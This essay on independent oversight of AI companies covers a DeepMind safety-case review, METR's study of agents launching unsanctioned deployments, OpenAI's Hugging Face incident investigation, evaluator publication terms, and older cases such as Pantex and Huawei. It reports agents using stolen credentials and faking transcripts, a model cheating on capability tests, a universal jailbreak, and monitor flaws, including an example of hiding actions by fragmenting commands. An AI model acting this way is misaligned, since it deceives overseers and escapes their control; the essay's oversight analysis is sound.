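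Other gaps came from missing definitions. DeepMind hadn't defined "severe harm" in the paper, so the reviewers had to supply their own threshold. It also hadn't said whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included the tools it could use. The reviewers also wanted firmer criteria for when the case would expire, since awareness of its situation makes a model more useful and DeepMind would presumably be trying to improve that awareness.

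These criticisms are fair if DeepMind relied on the case when it decided to deploy the model. The reviewers couldn't establish whether it had, and they admit they applied the standard for a deployment decision. If the paper was only exploratory research, they were too hard on it. Some of the missing definitions may also exist in internal documents. A panel with restricted access could have settled both points by asking DeepMind.

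Barrett and colleagues recommend that future reviewers find out at the start what decision the case supports, what system it covers and when it expires. Reviewers should list the dangers themselves before they read the developer's list, and guess which part of the argument is weakest before they ask what the developer thinks. A developer that has to keep evidence confidential should say that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, show it to trusted outsiders.

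The team noted many of the problems on its first reading, then spent months documenting them. The reviewers say that with closer contact, they might have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material before continuing. Earlier rejection should appeal to AI companies that complain about slow reviews.

### METR's pilot at four companies

While the DeepMind team tested one argument about one model, METR assessed whole companies in its pilot of February and March 2026. It examined whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, and how hard such a deployment would be to stop.

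Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. Each also supplied private information about what those models could do, how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its systems were improving. METR tested the models itself and combined the results with the companies' information and public research. It sorted the evidence into means (what harm the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them).

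METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report on all four. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which METR considered an improvement on some of its earlier agreements.

Each company could withdraw for any reason, without METR telling readers, until it had approved the use of its private information in the public report. The four named companies evidently stayed, but readers can't tell whether another joined and then withdrew.

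Silent withdrawals can bias a study's findings because companies with something to hide have the most reason to leave. Suppose ten companies join a study and four have a serious problem. If two of those four withdraw silently, the public report covers eight companies, two of which have the problem. The rate appears to be 25% when it is really 40%, even though every sentence in the report is accurate.

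A company's right to leave can also affect the evidence when no company uses it, because evaluators may soften their findings to keep a company from leaving. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced the silent exit option and some smaller judgments. It said it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

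All of this favours reassuring conclusions, so the pilot's finding that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments is more trustworthy than its finding that they couldn't make those deployments very robust. METR expected the second finding to become outdated quickly because the agents were improving.

Letting companies withdraw without disclosure was probably a reasonable concession for a first attempt, since some might otherwise have refused to take part. For later rounds, METR could name the participants on the first day, or at least publish how many had started. Readers would then know whether any company had withdrawn.

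### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) had a cooperative company and plenty of raw data, but very little time, when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives an unusually full account of how they worked and what they couldn't check.

On July 29 the investigators agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six covered which models had taken part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and how they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigators also couldn't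 run experiments on the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. At 30 seconds each, reading them all would take one person about 583 hours. Three people working eight hours a day for six days have 144 hours. The investigators worked late, but even 16-hour days would have given them only 288 hours.

The messages made up less of the material than the transcripts, about 1,300 in all, which recorded what individual agents did and thought. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts alone were as long as 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, three people reading full time would need about 13 years to finish them.

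The AI agents that did most of the reading for them ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI supplied free. The agents searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, picked out passages for the humans to read, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation".

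Splitting the six days into three visits proved useful. During the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To find out how much was missing, they took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the attack, and they could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

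OpenAI then invited them back and provided a much fuller set. This time they traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely source. They rewrote much of the report as a result. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have published a draft saying they couldn't draw confident conclusions.

OpenAI deserves credit for extending the investigation, which it could have declined to do. The Decoder reported that, according to METR, a full inquiry into such an incident, including its root causes, could take weeks or months, but narrower ones can establish basic facts sooner. In this case, six days was enough to establish many of the facts.

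### Checking the work of AI agents

Wijk and colleagues don't think they could have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI, and they are surely right. But they identify three dangers in having relied on it.

One problem is plain error. An analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another agent reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Greenblatt wrote, in a post quoted by Mother Jones, that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

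Bias is harder to spot, and asking the same model twice doesn't provide an independent opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an analysis agent didn't clearly say that another agent's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second agent, asked to check the analysis, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents in the attack had approved.

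The third danger is deception. GPT-5.6 Sol was itself one of the models involved in the incident. Cotra told Axios that the investigators don't believe it misled them, but that they can't confirm this. Agents had also faked small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. An early search for deception missed this, and the investigators found it only with a more specific search on their last visit.

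The best protection is to give the agents work that a person can check quickly. An agent asked to "find the line where this message was written" has to point to the line, and a person can then look at it. "Summarise how the agents felt about breaking the rules" is a bad task because checking the answer means reading everything the agent read.

Investigators should sample the messages the agents dismissed as well as those they flagged. If a person reads 100 randomly chosen messages that an agent marked as irrelevant and finds no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below 3% (by the statistical "rule of three", the limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). At five minutes a message, this takes one person about a day. But 3% of 70,000 messages is 2,100, so a rare and important one could easily be missed.

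The investigators could test how well the agents find rare events by writing a few dozen fake passages of the kind they are looking for, hiding them in the files and counting how many the agents find. An agent that misses a third of the fakes probably misses at least a third of the real ones, which are likely to be subtler. For questions where the model might have a motive to mislead, the investigators could repeat the search with another developer's model. If OpenAI didn't want to send its logs to a competitor, it could run an openly available model on its own machines.

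People still need to read some of the raw material, preferably before they see any summaries. The novelist Robin Sloan points out that people who ask an AI to read a pile of documents get answers to their questions, but reading the documents themselves would also give them new questions. The investigators at OpenAI read many messages and some randomly chosen stretches of transcript, but they had only six days to answer seven questions fixed in advance, which left little time to pursue new ones.

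## Reporting findings that cannot be fully published

OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of the independent report on the Hugging Face incident before it came out, and removed some non-public information, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which relays a Reuters story. The investigators said their main conclusions stayed the same. Readers can't compare the two versions, so they have to decide whether to believe the investigators. Roughly the same is true for any panel that sees secret information, but how much readers must take on trust depends on the form of the report.

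### Four forms of report

A panel can write only a secret report. The official who commissioned it gets all the evidence and can act on it the same day. Nobody else can act on it, including the legislators who approve funding, and the public may not know the report exists. This works well if one person has the authority to decide and wants the answer, but a person who dislikes the answer can suppress the report.

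Some panels give the sponsor a secret report and the public a summary. After METR and Redwood tested OpenAI's monitoring of its agents in the summer of 2026, CNA reported that the company received 61 pages and the public received a broad account of the findings. Outsiders learned that agents could have used one flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, also had a weakness that might let its agents bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. A regulator or a large customer could question OpenAI about these flaws, but could not tell from the summary how easy they were to exploit.

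A redacted public report leaves out pieces of the original text. Readers can follow most of the reasoning and, if the publisher marks the gaps, see where it depends on something they can't read. They still need to know whether the missing pieces matter. In its pilot study of four AI companies, METR stated that, except where noted, nobody had redacted anything important to its conclusions. Evaluators can also check someone else's redactions. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could judge what the public was missing.

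The public sometimes gets a verdict with no evidence. People can act on it quickly, but they can check little except the panel's reputation. Even an accurate verdict can mislead them, as the biosecurity board's first statement on the bird flu papers did by leaving out the board's conditions.

### The supersonic transport report

In early 1969 President Nixon had to decide whether the government should keep paying Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner. His science adviser, Lee DuBridge, asked a panel to review the programme. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist, chaired the panel. He also sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of mostly academic scientists that had advised presidents since 1957. In March the panel recommended that the government stop supporting the prototypes. Nixon decided in September to go ahead with the programme, and the White House withheld the report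 as confidential advice to the president.

Nixon was entitled to reject the advice. But Congress had to approve the funding, and its members couldn't read the most critical technical review the White House had commissioned. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against the airliner, using public information and without revealing what his report contained. He said the aircraft would make as much noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together.

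Two environmental campaigners sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act in *Soucie v. David*. (Edward David had succeeded DuBridge.) A district judge dismissed the suit, but in April 1971 a federal appeals court in Washington revived it. The court held that the Act applied to David's office because it evaluated federal research programmes as well as advising the president. The judges sent the case back without ordering the report's release, so that the government could argue for specific exemptions. They explained that an agency can withhold advice more easily than facts. The White House released the report later that year.

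By then it was too late to affect the main decision, because the Senate had voted 51 to 46 in March to stop funding the airliner. Garwin's testimony may have helped bring about that vote, but his report couldn't have done so directly, because the senators hadn't seen it.

In January 1973 Nixon accepted the resignations of the committee's members and didn't replace them. He also abolished the White House science office. Scientists have often blamed these decisions on public dissent by Garwin and by colleagues who opposed Nixon's missile-defence system.

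The timing doesn't suggest simple revenge, though. Garwin testified almost three years before the committee ended, and he remained a member until 1972. Nixon's stated reason was that government departments and the National Science Foundation now had enough scientific expertise of their own. His reorganisation also abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had campaigned against the airliner. The committee had been losing influence since the mid-1960s. Henry Kissinger's staff had taken over much of the arms control work, and the Vietnam War had damaged relations between the White House and the universities.

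Nixon's wish to streamline the White House explains why he closed an office, but it does little to explain why he wanted no committee of scientists at all, since part-time advisers cost very little. Dissent probably made him less willing to save a committee he was already neglecting. It is much less likely that he would have kept it if Garwin had stayed quiet.

Garwin's way of dissenting is still useful. METR has a similar rule for its staff, who must not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies and must back any comment rigorously with public evidence. The rule protects secrets imperfectly, because when someone who has read the secret file attacks a project, listeners will assume that the file supports the attack. METR also warns its staff that even confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information.

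The campaigners could use the Freedom of Information Act against the White House because it covers federal agencies. It does not cover private companies, so nobody can use it to demand the 61-page report from OpenAI. What the public learns about a company's models depends mostly on the company's contracts with evaluators.

### What AI companies let evaluators publish

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts with external evaluators. Under one of them, evaluators may publish their research only after OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it checks publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

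Under the same excerpt, an evaluator's own results count as OpenAI's confidential information if they come from a model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. If an evaluator finds that a model is so dangerous that OpenAI shelves it, the results therefore stay confidential, and the evaluator needs permission to publish what is probably its most important finding. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the company will usually have replaced the model several times.

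In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet two people told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By October 8, Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators. Anthropic said this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

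The terms of five engagements show how much the companies' control varies.

| Engagement | What the public gets | The company's power over the text |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI, June 2026 | A post with test results and conclusions | OpenAI had to approve the post and could legally block conclusions about risk that used non-public information |
| METR and Redwood's pilot at OpenAI, July and August | A broad summary of a 61-page private report | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redactions |
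| METR's review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, October 20 | A published review | Anthropic had a veto and didn't use it |
| METR's work inside Anthropic, terms of October 15 | METR's assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
| Apollo's work inside OpenAI, terms of November 16 | Two reports, with methods and limitations | OpenAI can request redactions, including of evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |

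METR says that under the June terms it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would review the report only for secrets, and that the review did not change its conclusions or tone. It also thinks it is reasonable for companies to check reports for accidental leaks, because they would otherwise share less. But it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, since OpenAI could have legally blocked some of the conclusions. An informal understanding is most likely to fail when a finding is very damaging, which is also when the public most needs to see it.

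METR published its review of Anthropic's misalignment section on October 20. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, so the veto did no visible damage. A veto can still bias the public record in the same ways as the right to withdraw silently from METR's four-company pilot, because outsiders see only the reviews that a company chose not to block, however many others it has blocked.

There is some evidence that Anthropic tolerates criticism. In May 2026, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR published this conclusion even though it had seen non-public material for the review.

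Anthropic's newer terms give METR the right to object publicly to redactions, which was previously only tolerated. The terms allow redactions in areas such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. This list may not be complete, and a longer one would give Anthropic more ways to remove evidence about risk. The right to object is a reasonable safeguard because METR can tell the public if Anthropic interprets the list too broadly.

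Less established evaluators don't get this deal. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, those in Anthropic's first tier need its approval to publish. Anthropic says this is because new evaluators are still learning how its models work. SecureBio is in that tier, and Anthropic said it would consider giving it more access and wider publication rights after its current review. But that prospect gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy while reviewing its work.

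OpenAI's terms for evaluators have also improved since the summer. OpenAI told Reuters in October that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions, which METR and Redwood couldn't independently do after the pilot. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce has a stricter limit and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

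### METR's transparency proposal

On October 14, the day before Anthropic announced its new terms, METR proposed that AI developers let evaluators interview staff privately and publish assessments promptly, and that developers be open about redactions and limits on access.

A company can get most of the benefit of a veto by reviewing a draft slowly enough to delay publication. If its lawyers spend three months on a draft about a model that goes on sale in one month, the report will come out too late to inform anyone's decision about the launch. A deadline for comments would prevent this. Companies had a week in METR's pilot, which suggests that a short deadline is workable.

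A company gives up less by disclosing that it removed information than by disclosing the information itself. A reader who knows that the company removed the evidence for one conclusion can trust that conclusion less without doubting the others. If the company hides the removal, the reader will either trust the whole report too much or start to doubt all of it.

METR has made progress on this part of its proposal. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR promised to describe the scope, access and other limitations of its work in its report on Anthropic. Evaluators elsewhere have little recourse if a company refuses. The White House Accord calls for independent reviews but doesn't specify how to conduct them. RBC-Ukraine reports that more than 200 scientists and researchers have signed an open letter asking for full independence,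 broad access and protection from retaliation by the companies.

### Cotra's argument for publishing evidence

A report may be published promptly and mark all its redactions but still contain only the evaluators' opinions. Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that such opinions alone aren't enough. She works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, but she was writing in a personal capacity.

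She argues that nobody yet knows how to measure the risk of losing control of advanced AI, and that companies' claims about it are mostly too vague for an auditor to confirm or refute. She therefore wants outside investigators to spend less effort verifying claims and more producing evidence, and to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Other scientists would have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to accept their judgment on difficult questions.

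She expects several benefits. Companies could copy each other's safety methods, which they rarely share privately because of legal and social obstacles. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set safety standards. The public could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

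METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows why evaluators' judgment matters. METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on many of the tests, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answers. The result was about 11 hours when METR counted these attempts as failures, more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and about 71 hours, with an enormous margin of error, when it left them out.

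METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A reader who disagrees with METR about cheating can therefore use another figure and see how much the result changes. But METR also relied on the general trend and on private test scores from OpenAI when it concluded that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art. Readers couldn't examine those scores as closely as METR's own results.

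Cotra admits that complete transparency isn't possible, because investigators have limited time and companies will insist on some redactions. Her own team explained its methods at Hugging Face in an appendix but didn't publish its prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as she can. That seems optimistic, since the reader can't search the transcripts for anything the team missed, but the reader is still much better off than with only a verdict.

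Her argument also shows how much company secrecy differs from the kind at issue in *Soucie v. David*. The judges protected advice more than facts so that officials could speak frankly. AI companies now let evaluators publish many of their opinions but guard the facts behind those opinions more closely.

### The case for confidentiality

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends secrecy on the grounds that publication could enable misuse or expose commercially sensitive information. Both are real problems, and so is the risk that people will write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their work.

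Engineers may stop putting their doubts in emails if they think the press will publish them. A company may even stop looking for problems. METR raised this possibility in 2025 while arguing for more disclosure, according to a summary by PulseAugur. METR suggested sharing the most sensitive findings only with governments, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. That would preserve some candour and still let someone outside the company act. Protecting candour is a good reason to withhold engineers' names and early drafts, but not the evaluators' final conclusions.

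Commercial secrets are harder to separate from evidence about risk. Cotra wants companies to learn from each other's safety work, but an explanation of how one company makes its AI research faster could also help its rivals speed up. Anthropic had METR redact some of the findings behind its November estimate of research speed. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Describing a monitoring system is usually safer than describing how a model was trained. But if a model learned to misbehave in training, investigators may have to disclose part of the training method to explain how.

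The best reason for secrecy is the risk of helping attackers, although that risk often doesn't last. Immediately publishing all 61 pages of METR and Redwood's report could have shown people how to evade OpenAI's monitoring. Security researchers commonly give a software maker a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish the details. If METR and Redwood had started a 90-day period when the pilot ended on August 11, it would have run out on November 9. Some weaknesses in AI monitoring may take longer to fix, but the company could then ask for an extension and explain why it needs one.

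Evaluators can also publish how serious a flaw is without explaining how to exploit it. Suppose a private report says, "An agent that splits its commands into fragments shorter than 40 characters can hide 340 of 1,000 actions from the monitor." The public version could read:

> In a test of 1,000 actions, one technique let an agent hide about a third of them from the monitor. The company removed our description of the technique. It says it has fixed the flaw, but we haven't checked.

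The redacted finding still shows readers how well the monitor worked, how many actions the evaluators tested and what they haven't verified. An attacker can learn from it that a weakness existed, but not what it was. If the company also wants to remove "about a third", it should have to explain how that figure would help an attacker.

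## Making the decision-maker answer

A company can announce that it has fixed a flaw when no outsider has checked the fix, as OpenAI did after METR and Redwood's pilot. A government can shelve a report without saying whether it agrees. A follow-up procedure, usually with six steps, makes both harder. The best time to agree on the steps is when the sponsor writes the mandate.

1. The panel addresses each finding to one named person who can order the repair. If a finding goes to "leadership", nobody in particular is late when no answer comes.
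2. That person gets a deadline, counted from a date that everyone can see.
3. They accept or reject the finding in writing and give reasons. If they accept only part of it, they say which part.
4. For whatever they accept, they write an action plan that lists each repair, who will make it, by when, and what evidence will show that it's done.
5. The reviewers test the repair themselves.
6. If the answer is late or the repair fails, the reviewers can go over the recipient's head to a board of directors, a regulator or a legislature.

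A recipient can legitimately reject a finding, since panels make mistakes and some repairs cost more than they are worth. But a recipient who wants to avoid an argument will find it easier to accept every finding and then do less than the panel asked. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board accused the US Department of Energy of roughly this in 2019.

### Recommendation 2019-1

The Pantex Plant in Texas is the only American site that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons. The board found that parts of the plant's safety rules for handling nuclear explosives did not meet federal requirements. Its concerns included the risk that technicians might fall onto a weapon or drop equipment on it, and that wood-framed false ceilings might come down. It had raised similar concerns in a July 2010 letter.

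By law, the energy secretary must accept or reject a recommendation like this one, in whole or in part, within 45 days of its publication, though the board can allow up to 45 more. If he accepts, he must send the board an implementation plan within 90 days of publishing his response and should finish carrying it out within a year. The Department of Energy admits in its annual report to Congress about the board (2026) that the work usually takes longer.

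Most of the dates below come from the letters and from the Department of Energy's public list of the correspondence, *Recommendation 2019-1, Uncontrolled Hazard Scenarios and 10 CFR 830 Implementation*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 28, 2019 | The department comments on the board's draft |
| February 20, 2019 | The board issues the recommendation |
| March 19, 2019 | The *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, publishes it, and the 45 days begin |
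| April 16, 2019 | The department accepts and names a manager responsible for the work |
| July 16, 2019 | The department sends its implementation plan |
| August 22, 2019 | The board objects to the plan and reaffirms the recommendation |
| June 5, 2020 | The department sends a revised plan |
| September 16, 2020 | The board finds the revised plan responsive |
| January 16, 2024 | The department reports that it has finished every action |
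| December 10, 2024 | The department briefs the board on whether the actions worked |
| January 30, 2025 | The board closes the recommendation |

The department comfortably met its first deadlines, but the board objected to its plan. In a letter of August 22, the board told the secretary that his department had accepted the recommendation in April but that the plan's terms "in fact reject significant parts" of it (DNFSB 2019). The board reaffirmed the recommendation, which then required the department to make a final decision within 30 days, publish its reasoning and report to Congress.

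Gordon-Hagerty (2019), the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which runs Pantex for the department, replied that there was nothing to reconsider. She wrote that the department had accepted the recommendation and had already completed 15 of the plan's 35 actions. In December one of her officials, a former member of the board's staff, was still defending the plan as "a good-faith effort", according to the trade publication ExchangeMonitor (2019). By then the agency had agreed to revise the plan.

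The revision improved the plan. It added actions on falling technicians and on the special tools that hold weapon parts. In its *DNFSB 2019-1 Implementation Plan*, the Department of Energy also promised evidence that it had completed each action and a federal check that the plant had carried it out properly. The plan eventually contained 69 actions, almost twice as many as the first version, though splitting one task into two can also raise the count. Since the department had insisted that its first plan was adequate, the board's second letter very probably caused much of the change.

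The board didn't get everything it asked for. Summers (2020), writing as its acting chairman, still thought that equipment such as transfer carts would prevent accidents more reliably than instructions to be careful, but he could only advise the department to consider it.

The plant also completed the plan before its remaining safety documents had been revised. In 2023 the agency changed the plan so that it required a schedule for those revisions but not the revisions themselves. DNFSB (2024) recorded that the plant had finished all its actions and, in the same letter, that the revisions would take longer than scheduled. An agency can finish a plan faster by moving slow work out of it, so reviewers should compare the final list of actions with the original one.

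The board then asked for the results of the agency's review of whether the repairs had worked, and closed the recommendation after almost six years. In a letter to the new energy secretary two weeks later, Summers (2025) wrote that the agency had corrected most of the problems, and listed three remaining concerns for the plant to address as it revised the documents. The closure came a day before the board's chair retired, which left two members and no quorum, according to ExchangeMonitor's *With Connery departure, DNFSB slips to 2 members, loses quorum* (2025). The timing may be a coincidence, but the board had a reason to close the recommendation before it lost its power to act.

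### What the board cannot compel

The board can't order a plant to stop work, fine a contractor or make the secretary accept its advice. But when the secretary makes a final decision on a disputed recommendation, he sends his reasons to Congress. If the board thinks a danger is imminent or severe, it also sends its recommendation to the president.

The secretary used his right to refuse a recommendation about the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, which supplies tritium, a radioactive gas used in nuclear weapons. In June 2019 the board warned that an accident there could give a significant number of people radiation doses high enough to sicken or kill them. The department rejected the recommendation in September, and the board reaffirmed it in December. The Federal Register (2020) published the secretary's final decision on June 11, 2020, exactly a year after the board issued the recommendation.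 Summers acknowledged in his 2025 letter that the department had installed some new physical controls at the site since 2019, but he was concerned about the remaining hazards. A new building that would have reduced them was on hold.

A secretary can also be very slow to accept a recommendation and carry it out. The board issued Recommendation 2020-1, on the department's nuclear safety rules, in February 2020. The final decision took until September 2021 and the plan until June 2022, according to the Department of Energy's *Recommendation 2020-1, Nuclear Safety Requirements*. One of the main planned results was a new safety order, due in December 2024 and then in March 2025. In May 2026 the department told Congress that it had paused work on such orders to deal with executive orders from the president. This explanation counts as an answer, and the board cannot overrule it.

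The board also cannot make the president replace its members. Summers left in October 2025 and delegated to staff the power to demand reports from the department. ExchangeMonitor reported that the board still had too few members for certain formal actions. These presumably include issuing new recommendations. The last member, Patricia Lee, was still waiting for nominations in early 2026. The secretary still has a legal duty to answer recommendations, but that duty has little effect if the board cannot issue any.

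Still, the board sometimes gets results without a formal recommendation. Designers of a new plutonium plant at Savannah River left out safety controls that other plutonium plants have because they assumed workers would see or smell an accident and walk away. Safety officials inside the department objected, but according to Summers, the department's leaders took decisive action only when the board objected too. This is the board's own account of its importance, but it is more convincing than most such claims because it includes an earlier warning that the same leaders had heard and not acted on.

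### The Huawei centre

Britain's best-known panel of this kind had better access than the nuclear safety board but far fewer procedures. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer, opened its Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Oxfordshire in 2010 so experts could search the company's code for weaknesses before British networks relied on it. Huawei employed the staff, who held high-level British security clearances. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, guided their work, later through its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

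In 2013 a parliamentary committee complained that Huawei was in effect policing itself. The government responded by setting up an oversight board, which a senior GCHQ official chaired and which published an annual report. Officials, network operators and Huawei executives sat on the board, and accountants checked every year that the centre was working independently of the company.

The early reports of the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre's Oversight Board were reassuring. But in July 2018 the board said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were under control. The centre couldn't confirm that the code it inspected was the code running in British networks, which weakened all its other findings. Huawei also had poor control over the software it took from other suppliers.

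In March 2019 the oversight board reported that Huawei had made no material progress on these problems, and described new ones. One mobile base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. When somebody finds a flaw in such a library, engineers have to update every vulnerable copy, and with 70 they will probably miss some. Huawei had promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering. The board regarded this as a budget for work the company hadn't yet specified.

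The October 2020 report found limited progress. In 2019 the centre had discovered flaws in broadband equipment so serious that British operators had to take extraordinary measures to contain them. The NCSC blamed bad engineering and did not believe that the Chinese government had planted the flaws, but other attackers could exploit them just as well.

Parts of the follow-up procedure worked here. Huawei's executives heard the findings directly, and the centre kept checking the code, so outsiders could tell that Huawei hadn't made the promised improvements. But Huawei had no deadline, and nobody had said in advance what would happen if it failed, so the same complaint could appear in the report year after year.

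### What changed Britain's mind about 5G

On January 28, 2020, the British government barred Huawei from the most sensitive parts of 5G networks and limited it to 35% of the rest. On July 14 it banned operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of the year and told them to remove what they had by the end of 2027.

The oversight board's reports had some influence on the January decision. In its published advice, the NCSC gave Huawei's poor engineering as one reason to treat the company as high risk, and cited the lack of progress between the 2018 and 2019 reports. It also gave reasons unrelated to the centre, such as Chinese laws that could force a company to help the state. But the centre helped Huawei too, because the NCSC advised operators to use a high-risk supplier only if the NCSC had a specific plan for managing the risks, and the centre was a large part of the plan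 for Huawei. ZTE, a Chinese competitor with no such arrangement, was effectively shut out.

US sanctions explain the July decision much better. In May the American government stopped manufacturers anywhere from using American technology to make chips for Huawei without a licence. The NCSC concluded that it could no longer be confident of managing the risks, because Huawei would have to redesign its products around unfamiliar parts. Oliver Dowden, the minister responsible, told Parliament that this was the reason for the change.

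The terms of the ban support him. The faults the centre had reported were in equipment already running in British networks, and the government let operators keep that equipment for seven more years. If those faults had been the main reason for the ban, removing the old equipment first would have made more sense. The October report also came out too late to explain either decision, although officials on the oversight board must have known much of what was in it.

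Politics may have mattered too. In March, 38 Conservative MPs had rebelled over Huawei, and relations with China were getting worse because of Hong Kong. The reports probably made ministers more willing to believe that Huawei would handle a forced redesign badly. But without the sanctions, the January limits would most likely have lasted longer, whatever the centre found next.

### GPT-5.5's safeguards

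The UK's AI Security Institute reached the fifth step with OpenAI in April 2026. The institute had tested GPT-5.5 before release and found it the most capable model yet on individual hacking tasks. The model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. OpenAI planned to sell it to the public anyway, with safeguards to block dangerous requests from anyone the company hadn't vetted.

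The institute's experts needed six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a technique that bypasses such safeguards for many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the final version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported, so it could not confirm that the problem was fixed.

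The finding seems to have had some influence, because OpenAI says it changed the safeguards afterwards. Transformer complains that the company had no obligation to act on the finding, and that the public has only OpenAI's word that the changes work. The newsletter accepts that the safeguards may be sound, and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts.

There are two ways to check a repair like this. Trying the original jailbreak on the final version could take minutes, and would at least catch a repair that had failed completely. Searching for a new jailbreak could take days, and finding none wouldn't prove that none existed. A company in a hurry has a fair argument against waiting for that search, but it's hard to think of a good reason to skip retrying the original jailbreak.

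The Energy Department's 45-day limit for replying would be too long for a model about to go on sale, so an evaluator's contract could require the company to reply before release and give the evaluator the exact version it intends to sell. If the company releases the model before the evaluators have repeated their test, it should have to say so in the announcement.

### The accord and the audit bills

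The White House Accord of September 29, 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each signatory's board, according to the Associated Press. It would make sense to send adverse findings to the committee. But because the accord is voluntary, nobody could enforce a duty to answer the auditor. A company that ignored an adverse finding would risk only embarrassment, and only if the finding became public.

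California legislators have tried two other approaches. Under SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certified model would have a defence against some lawsuits over injury or damage, but could lose both the certificate and the defence after an adverse finding. This would give the developer a financial reason to fix problems without requiring it to explain itself to anyone. But certification would be optional, so a developer that expected to fail could choose not to apply.

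The 2025 version of AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, and would let members of the public report auditors' misconduct. That might make audits more honest, but the bill wouldn't oblige the audited company to do anything about the findings.

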